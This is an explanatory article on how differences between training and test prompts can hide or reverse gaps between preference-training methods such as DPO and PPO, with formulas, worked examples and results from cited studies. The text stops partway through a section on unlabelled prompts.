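# Mismatch between training prompts and test prompts in comparisons of preference-training methods

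## How preference-training experiments are run and scored

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes responses like the marked one more probable. The approach suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or a readable style. It normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT.

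Researchers have since proposed many rival methods. They compare them by training copies of one starting model with different methods and testing the copies on a set of prompts, which often come from a different source than the preference data. For example, a team may train on summaries of Reddit posts and then test on coding and science questions. This mismatch between training and test prompts, or prompt shift, can hide a real advantage of one method, reverse the ranking of two methods, or make a narrow improvement look general.

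### One experiment from start to finish

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO) and compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. One of the tasks was summarisation, and its training prompts were posts from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had already generated pairs of summaries with a language model and asked people which was better. Each post, with its two summaries and the human verdict, makes one preference pair.

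DPO and PPO both started from the same model, GPT-J, after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. DPO trained GPT-J directly on the preference pairs. PPO required first training a separate reward model on the pairs to score any summary. It then adjusted GPT-J to write summaries with high scores.

For the test, the researchers took posts from the test split, the portion of the dataset that they had kept out of training, and had each trained model summarise them. GPT-4 acted as the judge. For every post it saw the model's summary beside the human-written reference summary, which served as the baseline, and picked the better one. The share of posts on which the model's summary won is the win rate:

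$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } b_i \text{ as a response to } x_i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a test prompt, $y_i$ is the model's response, $b_i$ is the baseline response and $n$ is the number of test prompts. The bracket is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. DPO won on about 61% of posts and PPO on about 57%, with each model always generating its most likely next word.

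The win rate is an average over one particular collection of prompts, so it can change with a different collection even if the model stays the same. It is also noisy. Near 50%, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 prompts and about 1.1 with 2,000.

### What the methods optimise, and where prompts come in

Each preference pair in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$, and a less preferred response $y_l$. The model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

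The reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Let $\Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$ be the gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big]$$

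$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over preference pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their hidden strengths. If the reward model scores both responses equally, it predicts a 50% chance for each, and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 higher, its predicted chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13.

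Prompts enter this loss only through $\mathcal{D}$. For a prompt unlike any in the preference data, the reward model still outputs a score, but training has not checked that score against any preferences. The loss also depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all the scores for a given prompt leaves it unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero. If a model gets an average reward of 3 on forum posts and 1 on news articles, that alone doesn't show that it handles news worse. Comparing two models on the same prompts avoids the problem because the unknown amount added for each prompt cancels.

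PPO then uses the reward model in a second objective, which training makes as large as possible:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts on which the optimiser runs, and $y$ is now a response generated by the model itself. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the model's own responses, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the responses from collapsing into a single high-scoring one.

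RLHF uses prompts twice, and $\mathcal{P}$ need not be the same as the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so two methods can share every preference pair and still differ in their training prompts. In the summarisation experiment, PPO also trained on Reddit posts for which no one had collected preferences, while DPO did not.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works toward the same kind of objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes how it samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and grades each response against its own group:

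$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that response. Subtracting the group mean removes any constant amount the reward model adds for that prompt. PPO instead uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. But *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, omits the KL penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based checker instead of a preference model, so readers can't identify a team's objective from the name GRPO alone.

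DPO gets rid of the separate reward model with some algebra. For any reward function $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out once this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the difference between two rewards appears. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model itself:

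$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The score $s_\theta$ replaces the reward and rises as a response becomes more probable relative to the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response ten times as probable as under the reference model, with the other response unchanged. The argument of $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or 0.23, and the implied chance that a judge picks the preferred response is about 56%. Prompts enter DPO only once, through the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which also supplies the responses.

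None of these formulas has a term for prompts outside the training set. Even the KL penalty applies only to the prompts in $\mathcal{P}$. A trained model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises, and models trained by two methods with the same theoretical optimum can behave differently there.

### What can differ between training and testing

Prompt shift comes in two kinds, which often occur together. Domain shift is a change of subject or task. Rafailov and colleagues tested a mild case by giving their Reddit-trained models news articles from CNN/DailyMail. The task was still summarisation, and they changed only "forum post" to "news article" in the judge's instructions. Format shift is a change in the form of the prompt, such as from a single question to a conversation of several turns, or from chat to tasks where the model calls software tools.

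The responses in the preference data can also differ from those the model itself produces, which is called response shift. This can happen even when the training and test prompts match. For example, people compared Reddit summaries from a model similar to, but not the same as, the one later trained with DPO.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the result. In the summarisation experiment, the researchers used two versions of GPT-4's instructions to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's best ones. When asked only which summary better covered the important information, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time. When also asked to consider conciseness, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, even though the posts were the same. Human readers chose DPO's 58% of the time. The researchers had noticed that under the simpler instructions GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people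 did. If a study changes both its judge and its prompts, readers can't tell which change affected the result.

A *matched test set* consists of unseen prompts of the same domain and format as the training prompts, usually held back from the dataset before training. A *transfer test set* consists of prompts that differ from the training prompts in a stated way. For a model trained on Reddit posts, CNN/DailyMail is a transfer test set because one can state what changed. A general chat benchmark differs from the Reddit prompts in subject, task, length and often the number of turns, so if a method does badly on it, one can't tell from the score which difference was responsible. Both definitions concern only the prompts, so a matched test set can still be scored by a mismatched judge.

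### Three questions, and the test prompts each one needs

A researcher who reports that method A beat method B may have any of three questions in mind.

Comparing how well training algorithms learn the preferences they were given requires test prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, and a judge that applies the same criteria as whoever labelled the pairs. If the test prompts come from elsewhere, the results also depend on how well each method generalises.

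Testing which method's gains carry over to new prompts requires a transfer test set, and preferably several that differ from the training prompts in different ways. The comparison should also include a test set that matches the training prompts. Without it, a low transfer score could mean either that the model learned the preferences but didn't extend them to new prompts, or that it never learned them.

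If the goal is to find which model serves users best, the test prompts should resemble what users will send, in realistic proportions, even if the training prompts were different. A mismatch between the two is then not a flaw. But the result applies to a finished model, with its particular data and starting point, and can't easily be used to judge the algorithm. A method might make full use of a poor set of preferences and still produce a model that people dislike.

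In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly separate the ideal goal (a helpful, honest and harmless model) from the formalised goal that stands in for it, such as annotators' preferences. They place the algorithm between the formalised goal and the model, and benchmarks come after the model.

### The usual pairings

Many comparisons use a public preference dataset for training and a popular benchmark for testing. Two especially familiar pairings are HH-RLHF with MT-Bench, and UltraFeedback with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table describes them, along with TL;DR.

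| Name | Use | Contents | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Training | About 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two responses with one marked as preferred | – |
| TL;DR | Training | Reddit posts, each with a preferred and a rejected summary in the version for preference training | – |
| UltraFeedback | Training | About 64,000 prompts from six sources: dialogue, writing, coding, factual questions and standard language tasks | – |
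| MT-Bench | Testing | 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories | Marks from 1 to 10 by GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Testing | 805 single-turn prompts from several datasets | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, raw and adjusted for length |
| Arena-Hard | Testing | 500 technical problem-solving prompts | Win rate against an older GPT-4 |

The distance between training and test prompts varies widely across these pairings. UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2 both contain general instructions, and UltraFeedback even draws on the TruthfulQA benchmark. HH-RLHF and MT-Bench are less closely related, and Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA criticise that pairing as too indirect to reveal much about an algorithm. Broad benchmarks are a reasonable though rough stand-in for real use if the aim is to find the model that serves users best. But unless a matched test accompanies them, they are weak evidence about which method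 best taught a model the preferences in its training data.

### Two examples of reporting practice

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, compared DPO with their own variant, SquaredPO, which adapts the strength of $\beta$ to each response. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as outside tests. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), DPO and SquaredPO nearly tied, with length-adjusted win rates of 29.6% and 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and scores of 7.925 and 7.924 on MT-Bench.

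The team also ran a matched test on 512 examples from TL;DR's validation split, which showed a clearer difference between the methods. The baseline was the model before preference training. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, so longer training made the model's summaries worse than they had been at the start. SquaredPO's win rate stayed close to 51% throughout.

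The benchmark scores cover only the one-epoch models, and at one epoch the matched test showed no significant gap either. So we can't conclude that the benchmarks hid this gap, because we don't know what AlpacaEval 2 would have shown after four epochs. The benchmark results also include no score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training on TL;DR. Without that score, if two methods tie on a benchmark so unlike the training task, we can't tell whether both improved the model equally or whether training it to summarise Reddit posts barely affected its benchmark answers.

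Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, reported both in-distribution and out-of-distribution results for every method they trained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their training prompts came from UltraFeedback. They used its test split of 1,961 prompts as what they call the in-distribution test, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard as out-of-distribution tests. Four rows of their results, in percent, show why reporting both is useful. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and Mallows-RMJ-PO-Top-2 is their own method, which learns from rankings of several responses instead of pairs.

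| Model | UltraFeedback test split | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 42.5 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 62.4 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 50.2 | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ-PO-Top-2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

SimPO trails DPO by 12 points on the matched prompts but leads by one point on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. A reader who saw only the Arena-Hard results would call the two methods equal. However, the columns differ in their baselines as well as their prompts. The baseline on the UltraFeedback split is the dataset's preferred response, while the benchmarks use two versions of GPT-4, so a win means something different in each column. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO has the higher raw win rate, but SimPO leads after adjustment for length, with the same prompts and responses.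 The UltraFeedback results have no such adjustment, so some of SimPO's 12-point deficit may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Even when the prompts matched, the methods were trained on one model's preferences and tested on another's. Tang and Feng had the starting model write five new responses to each training prompt and used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to rank them, but the judge at test time was GPT-4.1-mini. The choice of judge can affect the result. On Arena-Hard, their method led DPO by 4.6 points under GPT-4.1-mini, but the lead disappeared when they repeated the test with GPT-5-mini (25.8% against 25.9%). They did not repeat the UltraFeedback test with GPT-5-mini, so the 6.5-point lead on matched prompts was measured only with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

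## How a different mix of test prompts can hide or reverse a difference

A win rate is an average over test prompts, and so is the gap between two methods' win rates. If one method's lead is larger on some kinds of prompt than on others, the overall gap depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

### The formula

Suppose we sort all prompts into domains, such as advice and code. Let $g_d$ be method A's advantage over method B in domain $d$, meaning A's win rate there minus B's, in percentage points and against the same baseline. Let $p_d$ be the domain's share of the training prompts and $q_d$ its share of the test prompts. Noise aside, the test measures this advantage:

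$$G_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d\, g_d$$

A matched test set has the same shares as the training prompts, so it would give $\sum_d p_d\, g_d$. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the mix:

$$G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{matched}} = \sum_d (q_d - p_d)\, g_d$$

A domain skews the comparison if the test over- or under-represents it and the methods perform differently on it. Sorting prompts into domains is convenient but not necessary. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the win rate as an average over any chosen distribution of individual prompts, which amounts to treating each prompt as its own domain.

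If A's advantage is the same number $g$ in every domain, the mix makes no difference. The effect becomes $g \sum_d (q_d - p_d)$, which is zero because both sets of shares add up to 1. A test on code alone would then give the same gap as a test on advice alone. The mix can matter only when $g_d$ varies between domains. Even then, the size of its effect is at most the difference between the largest and smallest $g_d$, multiplied by the fraction of test prompts that would have to switch domain to reproduce the training mix.

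The formula also assumes that both methods had the same training prompts. When PPO optimises on extra prompts that are not in DPO's training data, there are two possible sets of $p_d$, and the researcher has to say which one "matched" refers to.

### A reversal

Suppose A leads B by 10 points on advice and trails by 4 on code, and 80% of the training prompts ask for advice and 20% for code. A test with the same proportions gives A a lead of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 4 = 7.2$ points. A test with the proportions swapped gives $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 4 = -1.2$, so B looks slightly better. The models and their responses to any given prompt are the same in both tests.

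| Advice prompts in the test | Code prompts in the test | A's measured advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +7.2 |
| 50% | 50% | +3.0 |
| 29% | 71% | about 0 |
| 20% | 80% | −1.2 |

The result in the third row may be the most awkward in practice, because a team that got it would probably report that the methods perform equally well and not investigate further.

When both methods answer the same prompts, a change of mix can reverse A's lead over B only if B leads in at least one domain, because an average of positive leads can't be negative. When the prompts differ, the ranking can reverse even if A leads in every domain. Suppose A wins 60% of the time on advice and 40% on code, while B wins 55% and 35%. If one paper tests A on 20% advice and 80% code, A scores 44%. If another tests B on 80% advice and 20% code, B scores 51%. A table that combines the two results would show B ahead by 7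 points, although A is 5 points better in both domains. This is Simpson's paradox, and it is a good reason not to compare win rates from papers that used different prompts.

The advantage of one finished model over another can vary quite a lot between domains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions sorted by subject, and 29.5% of model pairs swapped order between science and "art and sports". Among pairs with overall accuracies no more than 5 points apart, the median pair differed by 1.24 points overall but by an average of 4.70 points within individual subjects. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings based on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, also diverged sharply in categories such as mathematics and data processing.

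These comparisons involve models from different developers. Two copies of one starting model, trained on the same preferences by different methods, have more in common, so the advantage of one over the other may vary less from one kind of prompt to another. However, researchers have also measured reversals between training methods.

Scores can also change without the gap between them changing. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, combines questions from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual models' scores by up to 13.5 points, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The same models came first and last, although one model moved five places. A source that is easy for every model raises all the scores together, and that common part cancels when we subtract one score from another, leaving only the differences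 in $g_d$.

### A dilution

The mix of test prompts can also hide a real advantage without reversing it. If A beats B by 10 points in one domain and ties everywhere else, and that domain makes up a tenth of the test prompts, A's overall lead is 1 point.

AlpacaEval 2 has domains of about this size. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) assembled its 805 prompts from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. A 10-point gain on the Vicuna prompts alone would add 1 point to the overall score. For a method trained on HH-RLHF, the closest match is probably the Anthropic portion, since HH-RLHF also comes from Anthropic. A 10-point gain there would add 1.6 points.

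Rarer domains barely affect the overall win rate. Frick and colleagues report that SQL database queries make up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena prompts. A 20-point lead on those prompts would raise the overall win rate by 0.12 points.

To see whether a 1-point difference is detectable, compare it with the standard error, the typical distance between a measured win rate and the one an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. For a win rate $W$ on $n$ independent prompts it is

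$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, this comes to about 1.8 points on 805 prompts and 5.6 points on 80. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it covers roughly plus or minus 3.5 points in the first case and 11 in the second. A 1-point difference is lost in either. (The 80-prompt figure is for win rates. MT-Bench also has 80 questions, but its marks from 1 to 10 have a different spread.)

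In their simulated comparison, Dubois and colleagues measured a win rate of 46.8% for both PPO and DPO, with errors of 1.8 and 1.7 points. These results are consistent with the two methods being equally good at everything, but also with one being 10 points better on a tenth of the prompts.

Dubois and colleagues chose their mix to imitate real requests to a public demo. Across 11 systems, win rates on their 805 prompts had a squared correlation of 0.97 with win rates on 200 real requests. But the systems ranged from a raw language model that won 11% of the time to GPT-4, which won 79%, and almost any reasonable set of prompts would rank those two correctly. We can't infer much about two training methods that are 2 points apart from a high correlation over such a wide range.

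### Why both methods should answer the same prompts

The standard errors above belong to one win rate at a time. A comparison has two, and the error in the gap depends on whether the methods answered the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out both cases. If A and B each get their own random sample, the errors combine like this:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

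With 805 prompts each and win rates near 50%, that is about 2.5 points. If they answer the same prompts, we can subtract B's result from A's on every prompt and average the differences. The standard error then becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results across prompts. It is usually positive. On some prompts the baseline response happens to be excellent and both methods tend to lose, while on others it is poor and both tend to win. A sample with too many hard prompts drags both win rates down, but it does much less to the gap between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the unpaired case to students who sat exams in different years: the one with the higher mark may just have had an easier paper.

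At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls from 2.5 points to 1.8, which halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Those benchmarks all used right-or-wrong scoring, so the rule may not hold for win rates from a judge.

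Pairing results by prompt can change the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose that on 805 prompts, A wins and B loses on 15%, B wins and A loses on 11%, and both have the same result on the rest. A leads by 4 points. If the results are treated as two separate samples, that lead is 1.6 standard errors, which most researchers would attribute to chance. Pairing them raises it to 2.2 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. This extra precision requires only keeping the results for each prompt.

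Averaging the results of several responses to each prompt helps further, because it reduces the effect of random variation between responses. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to pass the threshold without pairing and by 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

Even with pairing, a diluted difference takes many more prompts to detect. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a gap of a given size. For win rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap takes about 200 prompts. A 1-point gap takes about 19,600, because a gap one tenth the size needs a hundred times the prompts. Reporting the domain in question separately takes far fewer prompts, since a set of 2,000 is enough if 200 of them belong to that domain.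 The researcher should choose the domain beforehand, because someone who checks 20 domains at the 5% threshold can expect about one false positive even if the methods are identical.

### More prompts do not correct the mix

Miller treats the test questions as random draws from a larger population, so the standard errors measure how far the result might be from the result for *that* population. If the test has the wrong mix for the question at hand, adding prompts in the same proportions only makes the estimate for that mix more precise. In the earlier example, a test with 20,000 prompts, a fifth of them advice, would have a paired standard error of about 0.35 points if A's and B's scores had a correlation of 0.5. B's 1.2-point lead would be highly significant, but A would still be 7.2 points better on the training mix.

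A claim about subjects that the test doesn't include also needs wider error bars. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) treats the subjects as a sample, so each subject counts as one observation however many questions it has. A test with thousands of prompts in five subjects therefore has only five observations for such a claim. In that paper, differences between models varied more from subject to subject than between rewordings of the same prompts.

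### Limits of the formula

The formula works only for domains where someone has measured $g_d$. If the training prompts include medical questions and the test has none, the matched advantage contains a term that cannot be recovered by reweighting the test results. If a test domain never appeared in training, $p_d$ is zero. Its $g_d$ still counts toward the measured advantage, but it reflects only how each method generalises. The formula also cannot predict the effect of changing the training mix, because that would produce two different models with new values of $g_d$.

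It also treats each domain as uniform. "Code" might mean short Python functions in the training prompts and debugging long files in the test. To allow for this, let $g_d^{\text{train}}$ be A's advantage on prompts like the training ones and $g_d^{\text{test}}$ its advantage on the test's version of the same domain. The gap between measured and matched advantage then has two parts:

$$G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{matched}} = \sum_d (q_d - p_d)\, g_d^{\text{train}} + \sum_d q_d\,\big(g_d^{\text{test}} - g_d^{\text{train}}\big)$$

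The first part comes from the mix of domains and the second from changes within them. In the 80% advice test, A might lead by 10 points on advice questions like those in training but by only 2 on the longer ones in the test. A's overall lead would then fall from 7.2 points to 0.8, even though the domain shares match exactly. How serious this is depends on how finely the researcher divides the prompts, and benchmark names aren't much help in dividing them. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 65.1% of the English questions were outside the subjects their benchmark advertised.

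The third limit is that $g_d$ depends on what the judge values as well as on the responses, and what the judge values can change with the prompt. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that the value people place on accuracy varies across prompts and users. Differences between users matter because different people may judge different domains. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people and found stable differences between people in the weight they gave to several features, especially length. If programmers judge the code prompts and other people judge the advice prompts, the criteria can change with the domain even if each person's taste stays the same. Comparisons of whole datasets can't show whether a change in criteria comes from the prompts or the annotators. In *Feedback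 Forensics* (2025), for example, annotators favoured polite responses in two preference datasets but showed almost no such preference in general arena data, and the datasets differed in both annotators and prompts.

Suppose A writes longer answers than B in every domain, and the judge prefers long answers to requests for advice but not to coding questions. A will then have a positive $g_d$ on advice and a smaller or negative one on code, even if each method changed the model in the same way in every domain. The formula still gives the right total, but the reversal comes from the judge's treatment of length and is not evidence that A learned advice better than code. Detecting this would require a second judge or a comparison at equal length.

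### A wrong measurement or an answer to another question

Some test results are wrong because the test is faulty. A bug may cut off A's longer answers, or the judge may favour whichever response it reads first. Fixing the fault changes the result, and everyone can agree that the new result is more accurate.

The 1.2-point deficit in the reversal example is valid for a company whose users send 20% advice and 80% code, and B is the slightly better choice there. It becomes misleading only if someone uses it to claim that B is better at learning from the original preference data, where A leads by 7.2 points. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports a real reversal among 15 models. Qwen3-Next-80B was the best on a test balanced across subjects, but the smaller Qwen3-30B came first on questions chosen for a legal chatbot. A law firm and a company building a general-purpose assistant could both be right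 to pick different models from these results.

The same ambiguity exists even without a mismatch. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar ones. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, so NIST asks evaluators to say which they mean. For preference training, evaluators also need to say which prompts the wider universe contains. A paper that reports $g_d$ and the number of prompts for each domain lets readers calculate the result for their own mix, at least for the domains it tested.

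## Why training methods respond differently to unfamiliar prompts

The gap $g_d$ between two methods can vary from one kind of prompt to another, even when both methods start from the same model and train on the same preference pairs. One reason is that DPO and PPO generalise differently to prompts outside the preference data.

### How each method reaches prompts without labels

DPO's loss covers only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so a model training on Reddit posts could get worse at summarising news without changing the loss. *GIFT* (2025), which proposes combining GRPO and DPO, points out that a reward model, by contrast, can give feedback on arbitrary prompts. A team with preference data only for Reddit posts could add unlabelled news articles to $\mathcal{P}$, the prompts the optimiser runs on, and PPO would then train the model to write high-scoring news summaries. Whether people would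 like those summaries depends on how well the reward model generalises.

PPO also trains on the model's own responses, where DPO uses the two in each pair. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, separate the errors that result from these choices of prompts and responses. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a model $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ the best possible model. For simplified versions of the methods without a KL penalty, they prove that

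$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{reward model}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{pairs only}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error of the learned reward on any prompt and response, $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from sampling a limited number of prompts, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the error from sampling a limited number of responses to each prompt. With a reward model, $\varepsilon_a$ disappears because the team can generate and score as many new responses as its compute allows. Adding unlabelled prompts reduces $\varepsilon_s$. Neither step reduces $\varepsilon_r$, which depends on the preference data. These are worst-case bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better model.

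The same paper tests the idea on contextual bandits, simple decision problems in which a program receives a situation (the "prompt") and picks one action (the "response"). In the linear version, the prompt is a number between 0 and 1 and there are four actions. The programs learned from 20 preference pairs, and one variant also had 200 unlabelled prompts. The neural version used 50 pairs and 100 to 500 unlabelled prompts. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible reward, so lower is better.

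| Task | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts only | Reward model, unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reward and policy use the same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, reward and policy use different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 to 0.197 |

In the linear tasks, most of the improvement came from scoring new responses, and the unlabelled prompts added little. The unlabelled prompts added much more with neural networks. Plots of the learned behaviour for the second task show that DPO is close to the best choice near the labelled prompts and further from it between them.

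However, the test prompts came from the same uniform distribution as the training prompts. The experiment therefore shows what happens when very few preference labels cover a distribution thinly, which is a different problem from prompt shift.

A separate reward model doesn't always help. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare RLHF and DPO assuming unlimited preference data. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the language model can't represent the ideal behaviour. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the language model can represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can't represent people's true preferences. When neither model is limited in this way, the two methods perform equally well.

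In one task constructed to favour RLHF when data is limited, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and there are $n$ preference pairs. DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model restricted to a few features can reduce the error to about $k \log d / n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, these rates are $1{,}000/n$ and about $69/n$, ignoring constants. The prompt distribution is held fixed, so two methods can differ even when the training and test prompts match.

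### Unlabelled prompts in practice

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on real language models. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and tested on 11 benchmarks. They first gave DPO and PPO identical preference data and prompts. Averaged over five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher overall. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness.

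These differences are real examples of $g_d$, measured in benchmark scores instead of win rates. A test with mostly coding questions would favour PPO, and one with mostly truthfulness questions would favour DPO. But the differences also depend on the training data. Most of PPO's truthfulness deficit comes from one dataset, Nectar, where PPO scored 8 points below DPO. With UltraFeedback, PPO scored 2.2 points above DPO.

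The team then changed only the prompts used for PPO. They tested on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the starting model scored 46%. They tried random UltraFeedback prompts, mathematics prompts from various datasets, and problems from GSM8K's training set. With the GSM8K problems and a reward model of 70 billion parameters, accuracy reached 62%. PPO on the larger set of UltraFeedback prompts had already reached 58% with its best reward model, so most of that gain doesn't require GSM8K prompts.

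Mathematics prompts helped less with the smaller reward models. PPO using a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on GSM8K with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suspect that this reward model generalised poorly to prompts it had not seen in training. In terms of the bound above, this would mean that the mathematics prompts reduced $\varepsilon_s$ for mathematics, but $\varepsilon_r$ was too large there for PPO to benefit.

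They also tried to improve the model across the board by mixing 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts with the UltraFeedback ones, then sampling the pool down to its original size. Overall scores fell slightly with all four reward models:

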